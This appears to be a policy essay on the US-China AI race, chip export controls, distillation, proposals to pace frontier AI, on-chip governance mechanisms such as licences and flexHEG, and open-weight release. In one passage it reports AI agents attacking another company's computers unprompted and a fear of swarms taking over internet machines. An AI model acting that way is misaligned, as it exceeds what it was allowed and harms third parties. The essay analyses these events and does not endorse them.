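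In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that his primary concern was that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. His second concern was cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious failures of alignment (making AI do what people intend). To address the first, he wanted to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against large-scale distillation. To address the second, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether or not their weights were public.

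The ranking puts liberty ahead of near-term harm and apparently ahead of survival. But people rank dangers by likelihood as well as severity, and Amodei didn't separate the two. He may think that an AI takeover would be worse than Chinese military dominance but less likely. Someone who shared his values but thought AI takeover was the more likely danger could reverse the order.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the facts behind this argument. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to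 assume the United States would still control it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He supports the export controls but objects to the aggressively adversarial way Amodei presents them. In terms of the racing model, he wants a larger lead without the added enmity.

### What chip denial has achieved

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch dates models by their public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the estimated American lead.

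The same article explains the size of the gap with estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and it estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of them. Other estimates are broadly similar but vary a good deal.

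These figures are weak evidence of how much of the gap the chip controls caused. American companies have also spent heavily on data centres, and would probably have more compute than their Chinese rivals even without the controls. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if Nvidia had been free to sell its chips in China.

The controls have not kept Chinese developers from getting tens of thousands of advanced chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American investors in early 2025, had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, according to an unconfirmed estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. These included some 10,000 H100s, which must have reached it through smugglers or a foreign shell company. Amodei replied that the controls were not designed to stop purchases of that size. He thought they could stop a company from getting a million chips, since a purchase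 worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide.

Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had used data centres to train models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The evidence on distillation comes largely from organizations with a stake in the issue. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges that it attributed to Chinese companies harvesting its models' outputs, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. ChinaTalk reports a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The White House has accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according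 to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain because it loses business to such models. IFP's estimate is more independent, but it draws on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation.

American developers have tried to stop the practice by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning and flagging suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that these measures will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. A coding model also still has to show the actions it takes on a customer's computer, and a rival can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

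ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, for all the ways a follower saves effort by staying close behind. Chinese laboratories can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, read about methods that worked, or hire people who know about them. The article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Amodei also thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier but cannot give China equal or superior AI.

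### Spending the lead on caution

The safety argument for a lead works only if the leader eventually slows down. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to think that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

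He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023, because models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. In 2025 he told supporters of a pause that their first task was to find compelling evidence of danger. By his own account, he changed his mind because the facts changed, while his criterion for success stayed the same.

His plan has three steps:

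1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

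Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Evaluators can reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow the company down. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, had set a similar condition in a post. They wanted a coordinated pause that would let laboratories verify that their rivals had stopped or slowed down.

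The numbers also make it hard to carry out the original plan of using the lead to slow down. In 2025 Amodei imagined a two-year lead, of which the United States could use six months. In 2026 he hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two, which is more than the whole American lead of seven to nine months. His solution was coordination, which he said would provide the time without sacrificing the lead. He still insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed chip restrictions and measures against model theft and distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. This plan treats the lead more as a condition for slowing down than as time to use up.

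The ChinaTalk article suggests that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead, because China would slow down too. If American laboratories delayed their releases by six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limits on compute would reduce the lead more, but probably would not eliminate it. If capability grows by equal steps with each doubling of compute, and a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) produces a 13-month lead, then each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months, and Chinese laboratories would then have less to copy.

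In his 2025 interview, Amodei had called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He and ChinaTalk disagree on a question of fact, and whether a leader can be cautious without a treaty depends on which of them is right. ChinaTalk's calculation is encouraging but limited, because it concerns models that other people can copy, and a laboratory that delays a release can keep using the model internally to build better ones. Delaying a release therefore protects the lead but does not necessarily slow the development that alarms Amodei.

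Money and politics also discourage slowing down. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He accepts that Anthropic's example can push other companies towards better practices,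 but Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes them to race too. He thinks even the best current practices are far from good enough.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic. This is a reason to let outsiders check Amodei's forecasts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

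### The bills of December 2026

According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, which the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell to Chinese customers case by case. The bill also aims to stop Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Its sponsors, Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, want Congress to have a larger say in changes to export rules, which would make it harder for a later administration to loosen them.

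Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, American officials would first negotiate with allies whose companies make the tools, mainly the Netherlands (ASML) and Japan (Tokyo Electron). The administration would then have to impose American controls on sales by foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one allows this with American permission.

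In December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the sponsors needed to add both bills, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips, to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

The bills would probably widen the American lead, or at least keep it from shrinking. None of the terms that Eastland and Reuters describe would require American developers to use that lead for safety. The bills alone could satisfy someone who mainly fears Chinese military dominance, but someone who supports denial to gain time for safety work would also need a law requiring developers to use the time that way.

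### Objections from outside the alliance

The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, described Amodei's slowdown plan as a way to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A party newspaper has obvious reasons to oppose the plan, and its complaint about monopoly is inconsistent with the party's own monopoly on power at home. The reaction is still evidence of hostility. If Beijing sees even a safety proposal as an attempt to hold China back, years of chip denial have probably made an agreement harder to reach.

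The fairness objection is stronger when it comes from countries that aren't competing for the lead. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race, everyone else could lose influence over the rules. If negotiations fail, the MATCH Act would let Washington decide what Dutch and Japanese companies may sell. The November limits restrict Southeast Asian countries because of what Chinese tenants do in their data centres.

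Unlike most disputes about this strategy, the fairness objection can produce a criterion reversal. If everyone agreed that the coalition would stay ahead, avoid a catastrophe and treat other countries kindly, the strategy would be good by the survival criterion. Someone who thinks people everywhere should have a say in a decision of this size could still call it bad, because a few governments would have made that decision for them. Amodei's entente offers other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support, which goes some way towards a just distribution but does much less to give them an equal say.

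### The allied state as a danger

Some critics fear the government that wins the race more than the one that loses it. Amodei partly shares this fear, which is why he put democracies second on his list. Because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally keep soldiers and spies from turning on their own citizens. He would allow governments to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he wants absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also worries about too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

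In June 2026 the American government used export controls against an American company's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It switched off both models for everyone because, The Next Web reports, it couldn't practically check nationality across a shared service.

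Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company examined a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a separate letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders.

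The order also seems to have helped a rival, at least commercially. The Chinese company Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and cited the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%.

The episode is limited evidence for the liberty objection. The government didn't take over the models or use them against anyone, and its order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The account of the government's reasons also comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Someone judging by near-term harm could defend a quick and overcautious order if officials really believed that criminals could misuse the model.

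The US government used export controls, which were designed to deny technology to adversaries, against a domestic company and allied citizens without giving detailed reasons. A product with hundreds of millions of users became unavailable the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as an escalation in the American use of export controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

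## Designs for controls built into AI chips, 2023 to 2026

Export rules are much harder to enforce on a chip once it has been smuggled abroad. Since 2023, researchers and officials have considered building the rules into the chips themselves. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that reports on or restricts how people use the chip. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department asked for comments on such features. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed putting them in every data-centre AI chip subject to export controls.

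The Center for a New American Security wanted export controls on AI chips to be better enforced and less restrictive. It argued that the controls have to be broad to be effective, which costs American chip companies sales and alienates partner countries. If chips could enforce a narrower rule themselves, the government could allow more exports. Later, the same features might help countries check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Critics said one government or a few companies could use these features to decide what everyone else may compute.

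### A licence that the owner must renew

The simplest design makes a chip depend on a digital signature. Whoever holds a private key can sign a file with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reported on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They divide the system into a licence, a meter and a throttle, following a January 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. It would work like this:

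1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip an ID number and the licensor's public key, in memory that nobody can alter later.
2. The licensor, which could be a regulator or the manufacturer, writes a licence for one chip. The licence contains the chip's ID, a serial number and an amount of computing, and the licensor signs it with the private key.
3. The chip checks the signature, so that the owner can't forge a licence. It checks the ID, so that one licence can't serve many chips, and it rejects any serial number that isn't higher than the last, so that the owner can't use a licence twice.
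4. The meter counts down the allowance as the chip works. It could count time, energy, memory transfers, arithmetic operations or clock cycles, which are easy to track.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the throttle slows or stops the chip until the owner installs a new licence. In the RAND version, the chip drops to 1% of its performance.

The size of the allowance determines how quickly a refusal to renew the licence takes effect. A chip running at 1.5 billion clock cycles a second uses about 3.9 quadrillion cycles in 30 days of constant work. An owner with a licence for that many cycles could keep working for up to a month after the licensor decided to cut them off. Smaller allowances give the licensor faster control but make the owner more dependent. Engineers call the scheme offline licensing because the owner can load the licence as a file, without connecting the chip to the internet.

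A chip's owner could physically tamper with its meter, throttle or stored keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to make this harder by scattering thousands of independent security blocks across each chip. Each block would control a circuit the chip can't work without, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

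New chips take years to design. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) therefore proposes a control that a manufacturer could deliver sooner through firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features.

### Signed statements about a chip's work

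Attestation provides evidence of what a chip is or has done, while a licence controls what it may do next. The manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip, where the owner can't read it. A protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, records facts such as which firmware is running or how much computing a job has used. The chip signs the record with the private key, and an outsider checks the signature with the matching public key.

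*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that pass signed receipts along with their results, so that an outsider doesn't have to see everything. If three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model, their receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁵, and the final statement could contain only the fact that the total is below 10²⁶. A company could also account for all the work its chips could have done in a given period to prove that it had not trained a forbidden model.

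Attestation by itself doesn't stop anyone, because a user can decline to provide it, or provide it for some chips and hide others. CNAS would therefore combine it with licences, so that a user who refused a legally required check could lose the right to operate the chip. Location verification, which uses technical checks to establish where a chip is, also relies on a key that the owner can't copy.

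The signed record does not show intentions. If a company uses AI to search software for security holes, the computation looks the same whether the company plans to repair the holes or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip cannot observe such distinctions.

### Limits on linking chips

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Limiting those exchanges would make large training runs difficult without affecting smaller jobs, and it would not require inspecting what the chips compute.

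In the "fixed set" design from the RAND paper, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. The chips communicate with each other at full speed and with everything else slowly. One proposal that grew out of the Commerce Department's request for comments would have allowed less than one gigabyte a second outside the pod. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it connects to, and an authorised party can raise or lower the permitted number of chips. The adjustable version makes it easier to replace broken chips, which operators of large clusters have to do regularly, but it also lets the authorised party lower the cap later.

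An evader could run parts of the training in separate pods and pass the combined results between them through a few compromised chips, which would cost far less than tampering with every chip. New training methods also need less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Models of that size are far from the frontier, so the limit on linking chips isn't obsolete, but it will probably become less useful.

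### FlexHEG and its retreat from full automation

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a more ambitious design that grew from an idea by David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The manufacturer would seal the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt or block it.

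The processor's firmware would contain the rules. If one rule capped the computing used to train a single model, the processor would add up the receipts during training and block any operation that would take the total over the cap. It could also prevent a model's weights from leaving the device unless the owner encrypted them for other approved devices.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed that the rules should change only if a set number of authorised parties sign new firmware. The processor might require an update every three months or so and stop the chip without one. If somebody broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the keys and blew microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. A companion memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists nanothermite, a mixture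 that burns extremely hot, as a means of self-destruction. It suggests a circuit that would ignite the charge whenever power failed, to stop owners from disabling the sensors by cutting the power.

In Dalrymple's original vision, the chips would check all the rules by themselves and report to nobody. The authorities wouldn't need to know who owned the chips. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later government could add a reporting requirement.

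By 2025 Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. They couldn't define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check. Nobody could justify fully trusting an untested device, so inspectors would have to visit, which would require a register of owners and locations. Restricting future updates would require a formal language that defined "back door" exactly, and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could ever change it. Even then, they wrote, there would be little guarantee that people with the power to set the rules would limit their own power.

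The 2025 flexHEG report therefore offers weaker versions of the design. Devices could verify claims without enforcing rules, or owners could bind themselves to a rule for a fixed period. If devices did enforce rules, those rules could require approval from several major states. These changes make flexHEG more realistic but give up much of the privacy that had distinguished it from ordinary licensing.

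### Built, half-built and imagined

Each design borrows from products that companies already sell, and this can make the designs look more finished than they are.

| Mechanism | Already in commercial use | Still proposed or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Intel sells licences that unlock features of some of its chips | A licence that holds up against a skilled owner with physical access |
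| Attestation | Nvidia's H100 signs reports about its state, and Google checks its own data-centre chips remotely | Proof of what a training run across thousands of chips did |
| Linking limits | Fast connections within groups of chips | Chips that block fast connections outside an authorised group |
| FlexHEG | Processors for encrypted computing, and open-source security processors | The whole sealed system with enforceable rules |

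In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a flexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They didn't intend it to meet their own security requirements. The memo from the same month rated the components between levels 2 and 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness and set the end of 2025 as the target for convincing prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules" and recommends pursuing licences and fixed sets in parallel.

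Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, complained in April 2026 that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write almost all of the literature on governing AI through hardware. Ansari said they refer to kill switches and on-chip meters without asking whether engineers can build them, how long it would take or which attackers they would stop. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Cloud billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection are deployable now. On-chip meters, off-switches, flexHEG and attestation strong enough for a treaty still need research. Schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start are speculative.

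The complaint is fair about much of the policy debate but less fair about the specialist papers. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on each mechanism, and the flexHEG memo rates the parts of its own design. Ansari also worked from published documents and tested no hardware. But the criticism of the scattered off-switches is specific and damaging, because 40,000 transistors is probably too few once a designer adds protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

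Timing may be a bigger problem. CNAS estimated that leading companies could develop secure mechanisms in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari adds 4 years, based on the CNAS researchers' work, for enough of the world's chips to have them. A programme that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Someone who shares Amodei's forecast of a critical period ending in 2030 has little reason to want the hardware versions, even by the survival criterion, and should favour firmware and inspections instead. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s has much more reason to begin.

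### The same refusal in two places

Suppose that a law forbids training runs above a certain size, and that every data-centre chip needs a new licence each month. An official learns from a whistle-blower that a company has secretly begun a forbidden run on 50,000 chips, and refuses to sign their next licences. When the current licences run out, the chips, without a valid signature, slow to 1% of their normal speed. The remaining month of training would then take more than eight years, so the official has stopped the run without anyone having to enter the building.

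Suppose an opposition party uses 200 of the same chips to translate speeches, answer voters' questions and edit campaign videos. A month before the election, the same official decides not to sign the party's licences. The chips make the same checks and slow to the same speed, so a reply that took two seconds now takes more than three minutes.

The chips can't distinguish between these cases, because only the office that holds the key knows why it refused a licence. The licensor also doesn't have to do anything, since machines stop by default and the victim has to persuade somebody to act. To close a newspaper, by contrast, a government usually needs police, a warrant or at least an order that editors can publish and challenge in court. The US directive that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 at least came as a letter to the company, which could describe it to the public. An expired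 licence could have the same effect without a letter. Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button" applies here, since a ministry could silence thousands of organisations with a handful of staff.

Safeguards can raise the break-even ratio a lot. With invented numbers, a licence that cuts the chance of AI takeover by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 0.5 points breaks even if authoritarian rule is twice as bad as takeover, a ratio of 2. Safeguards could be worth having even if they halved the benefit, provided they removed nearly all the harm. If takeover risk fell by only 0.5 points and authoritarian risk rose by 0.05, the ratio would be 10, and many more people could support the licence.

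Weak security worsens the trade-off between survival and liberty. Ansari distinguishes commercial evaders from well-funded criminals and from states with specialist chip laboratories. A state can take individual chips apart but can't realistically alter thousands by hand, though it might insert a back door at the factory that affects a whole production run. An opposition party has no such options. A poorly secured licence could therefore fail against the states that worry people who judge by survival, yet still restrict the users whom the liberty criterion protects.

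### Function creep, commercial control and security holes

Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, made the most direct case against these mechanisms in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 essay for Oxford's *St. Antony's International Review*. The essay begins with function creep, the spread of a tool beyond its original purpose. For example, police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a system that can monitor and shut down dangerous computing can also shut down computing that a government finds inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies it doesn't favour.

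The 2024 flexHEG report responds to this kind of worry in an appendix. It proposes putting the mechanism only in powerful data-centre chips, which would limit its use against ordinary political activity on personal devices. The mechanism would never report to anyone without the owner's permission and review. The report also argues that a determined government could get similar control by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy AI chips and ordering them to monitor their customers.

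That last reply is true but proves less than it seems to. The cloud scheme needs the cooperation of many companies, whose employees can refuse, leak or sue, while a licence key needs much less cooperation. Organisations also do more and more of their AI work in data centres, so exempting personal devices protects people less each year. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote more directly that a comprehensive global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They thought good design could greatly reduce that potential, and that devices limited to verification would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. The second claim holds only if the state can't punish people who refuse to verify, but CNAS proposed that kind of punishment.

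In the commercial part of the argument, Vipra compares chip controls to digital rights management, the software locks that restrict how buyers use films, books and music. Those locks tied customers to particular suppliers and helped to concentrate markets. A company that sells chips under expiring licences keeps control after the sale, and could use it to hold back competitors. O'Gara and colleagues mention some of the same uses as a benefit, since the mechanisms might let Nvidia stop customers from breaching its terms by building AI clusters out of cheaper gaming chips. They present this as an incentive for companies to cooperate, while Vipra sees it as the danger. The two sides seem to agree on the facts and differ over how much control a seller should keep.

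Another objection is that flexHEG processors could create security holes. The processor has access to everything the AI chip does, so an attacker who took it over could spy on the owner or disable a data centre. To reduce this risk, the designers would keep the processor simple, publish its design for inspection and let owners run the chips without a network connection. The enclosure would also block some physical attacks that current chips are vulnerable to, and encryption would make it harder for employees to steal models. Whether the extra processor makes a data centre safer overall is a factual question that nobody can settle until experts have attacked a finished device.

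Vipra's last doubt remains even with open designs. If the United States imposes these controls alone, other countries can't be sure that it isn't also making chips without the controls or adding back doors that only it knows about. Petrie and colleagues propose having rival experts review the designs and dismantle samples to compare them with the published documents. That could work among states that have already agreed to cooperate, but Vipra argues that such trust has to come before an agreement and that imposing controls unilaterally destroys it.

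### Six design choices

Much of this argument is about particular versions of these controls. None of the designers judges the choices by this report's standards, but the likely effects follow fairly directly from how the mechanisms work.

| Design choice | Survival | Liberty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | One government can act fast, but can also license its own dangerous project | One key-holder can switch off opponents | Other countries depend on the key-holder's goodwill |
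| Whether the rules can change | Updates keep up with new training methods | Updates can add surveillance, unless owners can return to a permanent basic version | Whoever signs updates decides for everyone |
| Scope | Covering only large clusters catches today's frontier runs but may miss scattered ones | Exempting small clusters protects most parties, newspapers and universities | Exemptions spare poorer users but leave the frontier to a few |
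| Use when offline | A refusal takes effect only when the allowance runs out | Longer allowances give victims time to go to court, and no data need leave the site | A buyer can keep working for a while after a dispute with the supplier |
| Public inspection | Outsiders find flaws, and so may attackers | Hidden back doors become harder to keep | Buyers needn't take the seller's word, if they can afford the tests |
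| Approval by several states | No state can exempt itself, but deadlock can block urgent changes | One government can't abuse the system alone | States share the decision, though perhaps only the strongest |

Exempting small clusters looks like the best compromise for anyone who cares about both survival and liberty. A frontier training run takes vast numbers of chips, and few political opponents need that many. In the 2024 flexHEG report, owners could always return to a permanently approved version of the firmware whose only rule was a maximum cluster size. The opposition party's 200 chips would then keep working whatever the ministry wanted, as long as the maximum was at least 200. The exemption gives less protection to larger targets, such as a rival company or a regional government. It also reduces safety somewhat, because an already trained model can do harm on a small cluster.

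Approval by several states is more complicated than it appears. Suppose five states hold keys, and a chip needs signatures from some number of them to keep working.

| Signatures a chip needs | States needed to license a dangerous run | States needed to shut down a lawful user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one | All five |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | All five | Any one |

If a chip needs k signatures out of n, n − k + 1 states can shut it down by withholding theirs. Requiring everyone's approval is safest against a reckless project, but it lets any one government shut down everyone else's computers. Requiring only one signature prevents that, but it lets any one government approve a reckless project. A better arrangement would require many signatures to change the rules and let chips fall back on the basic version of those rules if the states can't agree. A deadlock would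 then stop large training runs without affecting ordinary users.

Fairness can also count in favor of the controls. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable reports of chips' locations could persuade the United States to keep selling to countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies, instead of cutting them off for fear of smuggling. In a December follow-up, CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of features that would exempt chips from new export restrictions. Those countries would get more chips without gaining more say over the rules. O'Gara and colleagues want rules "agreed by democratic nations", which would leave much of the world's population subject to rules their governments hadn't helped to write.

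### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried to build government access into hardware before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy, split between two agencies. During each secure call, the devices also sent the key to that conversation, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authority to tap the line could obtain both halves of the chip's key and listen.

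The scheme was voluntary, and few people outside the government bought the devices. Civil-liberties groups and cryptographers opposed it, partly because the encryption method was secret and only a small circle could check it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones whose encryption keys were held by the US government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw. The receiving chip tested the block of data with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a modified device could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then go through, but the police could not decrypt it. Free encryption software was spreading at the same time, and the project had ended by 1996.

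The history of the Clipper chip supports several of the critics' claims. Splitting the keys between two agencies of the same government reassured almost nobody, which suggests that approval by several parties helps only if the parties are independent. Keeping the design secret hid a flaw that an outsider soon found. The flexHEG designers have committed to open designs, which avoids that mistake.

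The Clipper chip would have let officials listen to private conversations, whereas a licence lets them stop a machine without learning anything about its work. Licences are therefore less of a threat to privacy than Clipper was, but a greater threat to whoever depends on the machine.

Clipper's opponents could also install encryption software instead, which was available to anyone. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so buyers who dislike licensed chips may have no alternative, and the market resistance that defeated Clipper might not defeat these controls. This makes the controls more promising by the survival criterion and more dangerous by the liberty criterion. It may not last, since Vipra expects the controls to push China and others to build their own chips faster. Only countries with the money and engineers to do that would escape the controls. If exporters alone impose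 them, the controls could end up binding a university in a country with no chip industry more tightly than the rival laboratories they were designed to restrict.

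## Open-weight release, 2023 to 2025

People who oppose chip licences to protect liberty have a similar reason to want open weights, because nobody can switch off a model with published weights the way a licensor can switch off a chip. Between 2023 and 2025 the debate moved from whether open models could be dangerous to how much danger each release adds, and then to whether that danger could be worth accepting.

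### What publishing the weights changes

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't stop them from sharing copies, even by removing the weights from its website. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later. Developers also can't reliably fix a published model, because nobody has to install a corrected version, and people who exploit a flaw have good reason not to.

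The privacy that hides a criminal from the developer also lets a hospital use the model without sending patients' records to another company.

Outsiders can study how an open-weight model works and train it further, for example to improve its command of a language that large companies neglect. Scientists can repeat an experiment on it years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. But removing the safeguards takes far less money and skill than building a model.

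For liberty, the most important effect of open weights is that no company can cut off a model's users, as Anthropic cut off Fable 5's in 2026, or keep control over what the model will discuss. But open weights don't make users fully independent. Many people rent the expensive hardware that the largest models need, and the cloud company can refuse to serve them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) predicts that open models will increase competition among companies that build on AI, but not among the few that supply chips and computing.

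### From extreme risk to marginal risk

Many AI researchers came from a culture that shares software freely. When volunteers find a flaw in open-source software, they can usually write a fix that users install, so openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues argued that this won't hold for very capable AI models. Finding dangerous behaviour in a model takes a lot of work, fixing it is often difficult, and products built on the old version may never get the fix.

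"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" (2023) concluded that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to publish, at least at first, because they might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The paper accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far and that the models of 2023 arguably weren't yet that dangerous. It also said a model might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors controlled access, and let the public take part in decisions about AI.

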